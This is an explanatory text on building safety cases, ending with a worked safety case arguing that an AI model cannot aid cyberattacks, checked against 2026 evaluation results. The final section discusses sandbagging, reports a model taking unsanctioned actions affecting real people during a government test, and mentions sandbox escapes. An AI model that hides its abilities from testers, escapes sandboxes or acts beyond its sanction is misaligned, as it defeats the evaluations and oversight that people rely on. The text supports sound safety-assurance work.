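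Decades of flight are real evidence that an aircraft is safe, but they cover only the conditions in which it has flown. By Haddon-Cave's account, the Nimrods were getting older and flying more, and a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not raised the alarm. Past flights could not settle whether the aircraft were still safe, just as tests on slow temperature rises cannot show what happens in fast ones.

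Authors are unlikely to write "safe anyway" in a node, so reviewers searching the unsupported leaves wouldn't find it directly. They could still notice its effect, a long list of open risks, and ask for the reasons behind "improbable".

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted front-line operators and maintainers to have a major role in writing them. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped with the original case, and very few people there knew it existed. Involving operators and maintainers probably matters more than the new name, because people who had repaired fuel leaks would have been well placed to question the grade.

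### Assumptions that are false but useful

Engineers also make assumptions they know are false. For example, the owner's analysts might model the plant as having the same temperature everywhere. No real plant does, but the model is much easier to understand and check than one that tracks the temperature at every point.

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for such assumptions. These are models and simplifications that are not literally true but are "true enough" for their purpose. He argues that a claim or argument has to leave things out to be useful, and that a fully detailed description can hide what matters.

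This may seem to conflict with CAE, where a false sub-claim can't support anything. Bloomfield's answer is that authors can justify useful falsehoods with side-claims and assessments of confidence. One way to do this is to replace the false statement with a true one about the size of the error:

```
FALSE BUT     The temperature is the same everywhere
USEFUL        in the plant.

SIDE-CLAIM    In the conditions that the claim covers,
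              the hottest point is at most 5°C above
              the temperature at the sensors, and every
              part of the plant can withstand 600°C.
```

The system has 10 seconds to stop the plant after the temperature passes 500°C. At 5°C a second, the temperature at the sensors can reach 550°C in that time, so the hottest point can reach 555°C. This is still below 600°C, so the error in the model doesn't matter here. The owner can use measurements to support the side-claim, but not the false statement.

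Bloomfield describes this work as preliminary and says Assurance 2.0 needs a more explicit way to represent useful falsehoods. He also proposes that decision makers write a "Personal Understanding Statement" that explains what they understand about the system and why that is enough for their decision. To write it, they would have to consider whether the falsehoods are adequately defined and justified.

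Authors may use "true enough" as an excuse, much as people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". To prevent this, an author should state what the model is for and when it stops being good enough. If a partial blockage made one spot 100°C hotter than the sensors, that spot could reach 650°C before the plant stopped. The owner would then need a more detailed model, or a sensor closer to the blockage.

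## Attaching evidence and judging its weight

Now that the owner has dealt with the assumptions, the claims left at the bottom of the shutdown case need evidence. The owner already has a report of 3,000 simulated demands on the software without a failure. But a reviewer could believe the whole report and still doubt that the software will work in the plant. CAE authors can therefore attach a record in two steps, so that reviewers judge separately whether to believe it and whether it supports the claim.

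### Measured claims and useful claims

The lower step is the evidence incorporation block. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends using it only to support a measured claim, which states what the record contains. A substitution block above it leads from the measured claim to a useful claim, which states what the result means for the system.

Their main example is test coverage. Developers of critical aircraft software use a demanding measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to exercise every decision in the program and show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself. For example, if a program acts when readings 1 and 2 are both too high, the tests must include cases where both are too high, where only reading 1 is, and where only reading 2 is.

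```
USEFUL CLAIM     The program has no unreachable code.
                    ^
                    |
SUBSTITUTION     Code that ran during a test is reachable.
                    ^
                    |
                    +--- SIDE-CLAIM: Achieving MC/DC
                    |    coverage means that every part
                    |    of the program ran.
                    |
MEASURED CLAIM   Tests based on the requirements achieved
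                 MC/DC coverage.
                    ^
                    |
EVIDENCE         Read the result from the report.
INCORPORATION       ^
                    |
                    +--- SIDE-CLAIM: The coverage tool is
                    |    reliable, and the testers ran the
                    |    program that is now in service.
                    |
EVIDENCE         Coverage report.
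```

Unreachable code may be harmless, but it can indicate a mistake, such as a safety check that never runs. Full coverage does not show that the program gives the right answers, so an author who needs that claim has to support it separately.

Writing down both the measured claim and the useful claim can reveal that they don't match. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engines. The useful claim was about survival, but these figures measured damage only on planes that had survived. They showed where a plane could take damage and still return, so the high figure for the fuselage was not a reason to armour it. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting armour where there were no holes.

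The side-claim next to the evidence normally covers its provenance, such as whether the test process was sound. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest packaging the results with the tests, version numbers and equipment details, then adding a cryptographic checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.

If many records depend on the same staff, procedures and tools, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest arguing once, in a separate claim, that these are trustworthy.

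### How many tests are enough

Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of demands and that the demands are independent. The chance that it gets through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000, the owner needs so many demands that a system with a worse failure rate would probably have failed at least once. For 95% confidence, this means

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

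The owner therefore needs 2,995 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, the limit is 0.01 instead of 0.05, and the answer is 4,603.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would pass the trial less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on how likely the claim was before the tests.

If the owner allows for one failure, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one:

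0.999^n + n × 0.001 × 0.999^(n−1) ≤ 0.01.

This raises the number for 99% confidence to 6,636. The owner has to choose the rule before testing. If the owner plans 4,603 demands, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 6,636, a system can pass with either no failures in 4,603 demands or one in 6,636. A system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand then has about a 1.6% chance of passing, so the confidence is about 98.4% instead of 99%.

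The 3,000 simulated demands are just enough for 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. However, they tested only the software, which may fail on only 1 demand in 10,000 under the owner's division of the system. The same formula gives the number of failure-free demands for each claim:

| Claim about | Failures allowed | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
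| The software | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| The valves | 4 in 10,000 | 7,488 | 11,511 |
| A single sensor, apart from shared causes | 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |

The owner could cheaply run 30,000 simulated demands on the software, but opening and closing real valves 7,488 times might wear them out. Testing the whole system takes fewer demands, though each one costs more.

The calculation needs several conditions, which belong in side-claims:

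- The demands are independent. Running the same temperature curve 3,000 times on software that always responds in the same way is really one test.
- The demands match those in the plant, including how often each kind occurs.
- The failure rate stays the same, so nobody changes the software and the valves don't wear out.
- The testers can recognise every failure, including a trip signal that arrives too late.
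- The owner reports every result, including those from abandoned trials.

The earlier example of fast temperature rises showed how much it can cost merely to assume one of these.

### When testing alone is not enough

Some claims would take far too long to support this way. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of commercial aircraft, whose critical systems are allowed to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, and even 1,000 copies running at once would need more than a century. They add that if engineers know nothing about a system except that it has run for n hours without failure, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failure.

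But careful development and analysis usually give the engineers some confidence in the software before testing. If they are already 95% confident that it has no critical faults, the same n hours without a failure make it likely to run for another 10n without one. Regulators can also start by seeking assurance for only a few aircraft over a few months, rather than for the aircraft type's whole lifetime, and then use the operating record to support the next period. Combining both ideas, Bloomfield and Rushby think 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate.

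The method behind this is conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a belief held before seeing the evidence, and updates it using that evidence. Engineers can rarely say how likely every possible failure rate is, but they may be able to defend a limited statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The conservative version uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. The statement still needs its own evidence, so an owner can't justify less testing merely by feeling confident.

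### The Keynes and Good measures

A claim can be very likely to be true even though a particular piece of evidence does little to support it. If the owner was already 95% sure that the valves worked, and is 96% sure after reading a report, most of that confidence came from somewhere else. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures, which describe how much the evidence adds. Two of these are the Keynes measure, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, and the Good measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for wartime codebreaking:

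Keynes = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Good = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

P(C | E) is the probability of claim C given evidence E. Keynes's measure compares it with P(C), the probability of the claim before the evidence. Good's measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Both measures are zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

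Suppose the claim is that release 4.2 has no fault that could block a trip signal, and the owner gives it a 0.5 chance of being true. Outside engineers inspect the program and find no such fault. The chance of this result is 0.95 if the claim is true, allowing for a few false alarms, and 0.19 if it is false, because inspectors miss some faults.

- The overall chance of a clean inspection is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.57.
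- The probability of the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.475 / 0.57, or about 0.83.
- The Keynes measure is log (0.83 / 0.5), or about 0.22, using base-10 logarithms.
- The Good measure is log (0.95 / 0.19) = log 5, or about 0.70.

A clean inspection is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it raises the odds in favour of the claim from 1:1 to 5:1.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an expert who moves from "neutral" (0.5) to "confident" (0.9). The Keynes measure for this move is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm", but the maximum from a starting point of 0.5 is only log 2, or 0.30. The Good measure separates strong results better. It is 0.95 for a move from 0.5 to 0.9, and 2.0 for a move from 0.5 to 0.99.

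Critics can object that these inputs are subjective, since nobody has counted how often inspectors miss faults in programs like this one. If a reviewer puts the figure at 0.6 instead of 0.19, the probability of the claim rises only to 0.61. Critics can also point to psychology experiments in which people handle probabilities badly.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people don't need exact numbers, or even any numbers, and that the main benefit is in the questions the measures lead people to ask. Anyone using the Good measure has to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose the owner also cites a manager's signature approving the software. If managers sign for 95% of good programs and 90% of bad ones, the Good measure is only 0.02, and the signature raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.51. The reviewers might disagree about the exact figures but would probably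 agree that the manager would have signed either way.

The measures can also be used to check consistency. The Keynes measure should have the same value when calculated as log [P(E | C) / P(E)], so an expert whose two answers differ has made inconsistent judgements. This seems a good reason to use the measures for finding weak evidence, but the numbers shouldn't become a pass mark, because an author who wanted to pass could choose more favourable inputs.

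Authors also have to apply the measures to the right claim. Learning that a playing card is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, a Keynes measure of 1.1. It does not change the chance that the card is red, even though the ace of hearts is red. Similarly, a good report on the software makes "the software and the valves both work" more likely but gives no information about the valves. Each part of a combined claim therefore needs its own evidence.

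### Combining different kinds of evidence

The deterministic, probabilistic and qualitative arguments in the 2004 account of CAE rely on different evidence, and each has a typical weakness:

| Argument | Evidence about the shutdown software | What it can establish | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A proof that the program meets its specification | A yes or no that covers every input | The specification may be wrong |
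| Probabilistic | Simulated demands | A failure rate, with a stated confidence | The demands may be unlike real ones |
| Qualitative | The developers' experience and past work | A reason to expect few faults | The link to this program is indirect |

Deterministic arguments are usually preferable, but only if their weakness doesn't matter in the case at hand. If the specification leaves out sudden temperature rises, a few hundred realistic tests may be stronger evidence than a flawless proof that the system meets the specification.

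Using several kinds of evidence can help because they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose a second inspection team is as good as the first and works independently. If it also finds nothing, the odds in favour of the claim rise from 5:1 to 25:1, a probability of about 96%. But if both teams used the same incomplete specification, the second may miss every fault the first missed. Its clean report would then be just as likely with a faulty program as with a good one, and the odds would stay at 5:1.

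A second piece of evidence generally adds most when someone who has seen the first would still be surprised to see the second if the claim were false. After thousands of successful tests, another success would be expected even if the claim were false, so it adds little. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, in which engineers examine a program without running it. The owner should still check what the tests and the analysis have in common, since the same engineer may have misunderstood a requirement in both.

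### A reliability model for machine learning

A machine-learning component is harder to test because its inputs, such as camera images, are extremely varied, and a change too small for a person to notice can alter its answer. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, adapt the probability of failure on demand to this problem. They estimate the probability that a classifier, a program that assigns labels to its inputs, will mislabel the next random input:

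1. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. They estimate how often real inputs will fall in each cell. Together, these frequencies form the operational profile.
3. They try many inputs in each cell to find the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add the results.

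For example, if 90% of inputs fall in cells with an error rate of 0.1% and the other 10% fall in cells with an error rate of 5%, the overall error rate is 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%. Images have far too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues test a sample of small regions around images based on their data.

| Task and training | Errors on ordinary test data | Estimated probability of a wrong label |
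|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits, normal training | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| Small photographs, normal training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs they have altered slightly to cause mistakes. For the photographs, this nearly doubled the ordinary error rate but cut the estimated probability of a wrong label by more than two thirds. An owner who looked only at test accuracy would have chosen the model without adversarial training, despite its higher estimated probability of a wrong label.

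The method doesn't always favour adversarial training. In an experiment with a real wheeled robot, adversarial training reduced the average precision of traffic sign detection, a score that accounts for both missed signs and false alarms, from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large drop can harm reliability.

A reviewer should question some of these results. If the test data represent real use, the ordinary error rate is an estimate of how often the classifier will be wrong. For normally trained models, the new estimate is about 50 times lower than that error rate on digits and nearly 4 times higher on photographs. The altered images could explain the higher figure, but the lower one needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

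One possible reason for low estimates is how the method handles cells without labelled data. It assumes the classifier's most common answer in the cell is correct, so if the classifier is consistently wrong there, the method counts its mistakes as successes. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong if the classifier performs very badly in some regions.

The reported uncertainty also doesn't match the paper's formula. For the points on a square, the estimate is 0.004891, the variance is 0.000004 and the upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.004899. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which gives a limit of about 0.0088. The published limit fits only if the figure labelled "variance" is the standard deviation.

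Their CAE template makes such weak points easier to find. It divides object detection into classifying an object, locating it, detecting it in time and tracking it, but develops only the classification branch. That branch has a claim for each of the four steps and includes the assumptions as side-claims, such as "the data represent real use" and "the estimates for different cells are independent". Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify in practice. They also count only the first image of each object as an input, because later images of the same object would not be independent.

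### Evidence for a vehicle's sensor

Bloomfield and colleagues list evidence that could support claims about a self-driving vehicle's camera system. Their figures describe detectors available by early 2021, including the widely used YOLOv3, so they do not measure what current systems can do.

| Evidence | What it can support | What else the author has to show |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 processes at least 20 images a second on a general collection of photographs | The program is fast enough | It is accurate on this vehicle's roads |
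| It finds 87% of traffic lights in a specialised test | It can do this particular task | The test lights resemble those on the route |
| Two different cameras each find 85% of vehicles | Together they miss about 2% | They fail independently |
| Human drivers took over 110 times in 1.4 million miles | At most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence | The road types and drivers were typical |

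The figure of 89 crashes is very weak support for safety, since Bloomfield and colleagues put the rate for ordinary American cars at 2 to 5. Location also matters a lot. One traffic light detector had an average precision of 0.85 on German images but 0.51 on American ones.

Several images of the same object may add less evidence than they seem to. In one set of videos, the best tracking system missed people in about 24% of their appearances across all frames. It tracked 22% of people for less than a fifth of the time they were visible, which would almost never happen if each frame were an independent chance to spot them. This suggests that the system kept missing the same people, so the author can't calculate the chance of missing someone in every frame by multiplying the chances of a miss in each one.

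Retraining a neural network causes another problem, because it is hard to show what has stayed the same. Bloomfield and colleagues think test results from an earlier version probably can't support a reliability claim about the new one.

### Recording evidence against a claim

Some evidence looks favourable but counts against a claim. I. J. Good showed this with the claim that all ravens are black. He imagined two worlds, each with a million other birds. One has 100 ravens, all black, while the other has 1,000 black ravens and a white one. Someone who picks a bird at random and gets a black raven is probably in the world with the white raven, because black ravens are about ten times as common there. Likewise, a report that testers found and fixed 40 faults may show that they were thorough, but it may be even more likely if the program was full of faults.

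An author records evidence against a claim under a defeater, which can have its own argument and evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish an exact defeater, which negates the claim, from an exploratory one, which raises a doubt to investigate. The owner eventually has to refute an exploratory defeater or accept it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters can stay in the case as commentary, so later reviewers with the same doubt can see the answer.

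Suppose the owner tests the whole shutdown system on 4,603 demands, and the valves stay open on one of them:

```
MEASURED     The system stopped the plant on all 4,603
CLAIM        simulated demands.
                ^
                |
DEFEATER     The system did not stop the plant on
             demand 3,412.
                ^
                |
EVIDENCE     Test log and valve position record.
```

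The measured claim can't count as true while the defeater is unresolved, so the useful claim above it also loses its support. If the owner finds that the test equipment had disconnected a valve, they could refute the defeater with evidence of this, but deleting the result as "a rig fault" would not be enough.

If the failure was real, the owner has to change the measured claim to "one failure in 4,603 demands". This lowers confidence in the claim of 1 failure in 1,000 from 99% to about 94%, but does not refute it. The owner could instead find and repair the fault. The repaired system is a new version, though, so the 4,602 successes count only if the owner can justify a substitution step from the old version to the new one. Otherwise, the count restarts from zero.

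## A published case worked through: an AI model and cyberattack risk

A safety case for an AI model can aim to show that the model can't do something harmful, whereas the owner of the shutdown system has to show that a machine will act when it should. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template in CAE form for this kind of case. They argue from inability, meaning that the model couldn't give cyberattackers significant help even without safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. They chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood argument available. The model is hypothetical, so the template has places for test results but contains none.

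The outline below names the block used at each step. "Uplift" means help that lets an attacker work at the level of a more skilled one.

```
The model is safe to deploy.
 |  DECOMPOSITION by kind of risk
 |
 +-- It poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
      |  DECOMPOSITION by kind of attack
      |
      +-- It poses no risk of novel attacks.
      |     (monitoring, revision and emergency plans)
      |
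      +-- It gives no uplift in conventional attacks.
           |  DECOMPOSITION by risk model
           |
           +-- It gives a technical non-expert no uplift
               against critical infrastructure.
                |  SUBSTITUTION of test tasks for
                |  real attacks
                |
                +-- It stays below the threshold on two
                    sets of test tasks.
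                     |  DECOMPOSITION by test set-up
                     |
                     +-- It stays below the threshold
                         in this set-up.
                          |  SUBSTITUTION of a measured
                          |  score for an ability
                          |
                          +-- It scored no higher than
                              an apprentice.
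                                (EVIDENCE INCORPORATION:
                                 test results)
```

### From the objective to two kinds of attack

Goemans and colleagues only sketch the top level. They divide overall safety by kind of risk, including cyber risk, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the model. The side-claim is that the list includes every major kind of risk, and that risks acceptable individually are also acceptable together. They expect developers to support this side-claim with assessments by outsiders, including governments, and with standard hazard analysis methods.

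The cyber claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", which deliberately contains no number. The argument then divides attacks into conventional and novel ones, because developers can list and test known attacks but not unknown ones. The side-claim is that these two kinds cover every attack. Goemans and colleagues leave this as an assumption because they consider the two kinds to be opposites, and so think the claim is true by logic.

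The definitions of conventional and novel attacks don't cover every case. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, while a novel attack uses currently unknown methods. An attack using a technique that researchers have described but no attacker has used before fits neither definition. One fix is to define a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional.

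The definition of uplift leaves a bigger gap. A model might let each attacker carry out ten times as many attacks without making any of them more skilled. Both sub-claims could then be true even though the cyber risk was unacceptable. Goemans and colleagues list larger and more frequent attacks as a topic for further research. Until someone does that research, a real case needs a separate sub-claim about the number of attacks.

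### Choosing the risk models

The developer tests the claim about conventional attacks by dividing it into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers from a novice with no technical skills and at most $1,000 to spend, up to a state that can spend up to $1 billion and several years on one operation. They work through one risk model in detail, in which a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, tries to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI model can't raise this person to the level of an apprentice, who has one to three years of professional security experience.

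The side-claim is that the developer has chosen the right risk models. Published work by recognised experts or an outside review of the developer's own list could support it. One defeater is that governments keep some attack methods secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities.

The paper advises developers to test at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities. If an AI model can't help even with these, the paper considers it unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This inductive step assumes that a model that fails at easy tasks will also fail at hard ones, but models can have uneven abilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had improved at finding software vulnerabilities but was far behind another of its models, Mythos 5, at exploiting them. A model that is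 good only at finding vulnerabilities may be of little use to a non-expert but very useful to an expert who can exploit them. Developers should therefore also test some risk models that involve skilled attackers.

Every attacker on the ladder is also human. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a government test. A complete list therefore now has to include harm that no human attacker intended.

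### Replacing real attacks with test tasks

The developer can't test the model by letting it attack a real power grid, and instead uses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that should predict real skill. Goemans and colleagues choose "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice system. These are easy to grade, because the model either finds the data or doesn't. The tasks come in two sets, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.

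The side-claim is that a model that stays below the threshold on these tasks would give no uplift in a real attack. It has its own supporting tree:

- The tasks are adequate if they resemble the steps of a real attack or predict success in one. Experiments and expert opinion could support this.
- The thresholds are adequate if they separate the attackers' levels of skill. To set them, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices score on the same tasks when they have only internet search to help them.
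- Nothing else about the tasks matters. Goemans and colleagues leave this as an assumption.

The paper gives two defeaters. The first is that a developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly. The second is that scores on separate tasks may not show what the model can do when it combines its skills. Outside review helps with the choice of tasks, but only longer and more realistic tests can show how well a model combines skills. The human scores are also uncertain, because volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals would.

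The example of a measured claim, that the model "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline", also needs a small correction. A model that scored exactly as well as an apprentice would satisfy this claim, even though it could give a non-expert an apprentice's skill. The claim should require a score below the baseline by a margin that allows for chance variation.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

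A low score may mean only that the testers used the model badly. Goemans and colleagues guard against this in two places.

The first side-claim is that the chosen test set-ups cover the ways attackers would use the model. Its support is mainly expert judgement. In one set-up, volunteers get help from the model in a chat. In others, the model works as an agent, either alone or with occasional hints from a person. An attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent and might achieve more with it than by chatting with the model.

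The other is the step from a measured score to an ability. Its side-claim is that the testers drew out as much of the model's ability as the attacker in the risk model could. This could be false because the testers didn't try hard enough, or because the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues assume there are no other important reasons.

Testers can show that they tried hard enough by improving the prompts, giving the model tools and training it on examples of the task until further effort brings little gain. Independent reviewers can then read the records. But a state may have better training examples than the testers do, and other developers may hide their best techniques. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds low enough that some improvement after release wouldn't matter.

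Extra training is also their main check for sandbagging, since it would be hard for a model to keep hiding an ability while testers trained it to use it. They admit that this check could fail if the training examples were poor. In 2024 they thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. Anyone writing a safety case today would need new evidence for this.

### The branch that rests on promises

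Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer monitors the model and the wider threat, and has procedures for revising the safety case when something changes and for taking the model offline in an emergency.

At best, this evidence shows that the developer would notice a novel cyberattack and respond. It does not support the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises this part of the template for linking the evidence directly to the claim, with no argument in between. The criticism is right, because although CAE's basic notation lets an author leave out an obvious argument, it is not obvious how an emergency plan could show that there is no risk.

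Barrett and colleagues had already sketched a repair in 2025, with invented figures:

```
CLAIM      The model poses no risk of harm from novel
           attacks.
 |
 +-- The developer can detect a new kind of attack
 |   and take the model offline within 7 days.
 |    |
 |    +-- SIDE-CLAIM: Monitoring, revising the case and
 |    |   the emergency procedure follow each other
 |    |   without delay.
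 |    +-- SUB-CLAIMS: The time that each of them takes.
 |
 +-- A novel attack using AI does at most $1 billion
     of harm in 7 days.
      |
      +-- SIDE-CLAIM: Past attacks are a good guide to
      |   attacks that use AI.
      +-- SUB-CLAIM: No past novel attack did more than
          $1 billion of harm in the 7 days after its
          detection.
```

The paper doesn't present this as a strong argument, and it attaches a defeater to the emergency procedure, which is that staff may not follow it under pressure. The historical record also starts when someone detects an attack, so it leaves out any harm done before then. Taking a model offline doesn't undo the help it has already given, and it isn't possible for a model the developer has published.

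Still, the expanded version is more useful than the original because a reviewer can challenge each part of it. The developer could rehearse the emergency procedure, for example, and find out whether it takes two days or two weeks.

### Testing the template on the models of 2026

The best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Several AISI staff helped write the template. AISI sorts its tasks into levels that resemble the template's ladder: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

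Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In AISI's tests, it succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed AISI's other simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

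In September, Anthropic said that two later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, had the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 was better still at finding vulnerabilities.

Some sceptics think people exaggerate what the Mythos models can do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This may be a good reason to doubt that Mythos is unique, but it doesn't support the inability argument, because it suggests that the argument fails for two developers' models instead of one.

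For a model like Mythos Preview, the failure travels up the case like this:

| Claim | Effect of the 2026 evidence |
|---|---|
| The model scored no higher than an apprentice | Almost certainly false, since it solved most tasks two levels higher |
| It stays below the threshold on the test tasks | Also false, since one set-up in which it exceeds the threshold is enough |
| It gives a non-expert no uplift against critical infrastructure | Unsupported, but not refuted |
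| It gives no uplift in conventional attacks in any realistic setting | Probably false |
| It poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Unsupported, but possibly true because of safeguards |
| It is safe to deploy | Unsupported, for the same reason |

The first row includes the words "almost certainly" because AISI's levels describe tasks and aren't scores from a group of apprentices. But an apprentice who solved 73% of expert-level tasks would be very unusual.

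The claim about critical infrastructure still holds, but only weakly, because AISI's simulations were easier than real targets. The simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. A developer would also have to check whether a non-expert with $1,000 could afford as much computing as the testers used.

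The broader claim about conventional attacks is harder to defend because it covers every realistic setting, so one realistic exception is enough to refute it. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network, and many real companies have weak defences.

Better testing can't fix the argument. A model may have an ability and still score low, but it is unlikely to score highly on hundreds of varied tasks without the ability. AISI found that Mythos Preview's scores were still improving at the largest computing budget it tried, so the model's true ability is probably higher than the results show.

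The failure does not refute the top-level claims, because they are about deployment as well as ability. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and added cyber safeguards to Fable 5 for general release. The inability claim does not depend on safeguards, so it must be true of both or false of both. Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". Any good argument for releasing Fable 5 therefore has to rest on the safeguards. Goemans and colleagues call this a control argument, and Barrett and colleagues expected developers to need one as models improved.

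An inability argument might still work for much weaker models, but developers don't seem to rely on it alone even for those. Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 5 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, but still released it with safeguards similar to those on stronger models.

A case for a weaker model could also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the revised rate, capabilities would grow about 5.9 times in a year instead of 2.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. A developer who had set a threshold based on the first estimate would have needed to revise the case within months.

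### More kinds of claim to choose from

If inability fails, the author needs a different kind of claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence they found into types. Applied to the cyber case, their main kinds of claim would look like this:

| Kind of claim | Example for the cyber case | What the author has to show |
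|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The model is acceptably safe | More precise sub-claims, since this one is too vague to test |
| Marginal | It adds no more cyber risk than a model already in use | The older model's risk was acceptable |
| Constrained | It is safe while only vetted organisations use it | The developer can keep everyone else out |
| Limited by its own nature | It can't help attackers | The tests drew out its full ability |
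| Limited by outside controls | It can use only approved tools | The controls work, and attackers can't remove them |

A marginal claim will probably tempt many developers because some strong model is nearly always available for comparison. Lee and colleagues found that authors often use such comparisons without saying whether anyone had shown the older system was safe. Small increases can also compound. If each new model is allowed 5% more risk than the one before, ten releases in a row can raise the risk by 63% even though each one passes.

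The last two rows also need to be distinguished carefully. Lee and colleagues count a refusal trained into the model as inherent to the model, and a separate filter as an outside control. Goemans and colleagues would count a trained refusal as a safeguard, so an inability argument couldn't rely on it. This stricter reading seems better for this case, because further training can remove a refusal while leaving the ability in place.

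Lee and colleagues also sort arguments by their purpose and their logic. For example, an author can compare a system with a baseline, explain the cause of a past failure and show that the cause is gone, or estimate a risk and compare it with a limit. Two of their seven families of evidence, records from real use and studies of a model's internal workings, play little part in the template's tests. The types can overlap, so an author should use them as a checklist instead of looking for a single correct label.

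Their most practical proposal is that every case should state its thresholds or comparisons, its standards for evidence, and which events would require a new review. In the cyber case, one such event could be a new technique that raises the scores of similar models. No more than 10% of the studies connected claims to monitoring after release.

They also worked through a CAE case for a real system, a government pilot in which an AI model replaces one of two people who score bids for contracts. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so they made the marginal claim that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and a human paired with the AI 2.8% of the time, against a limit of 5%.

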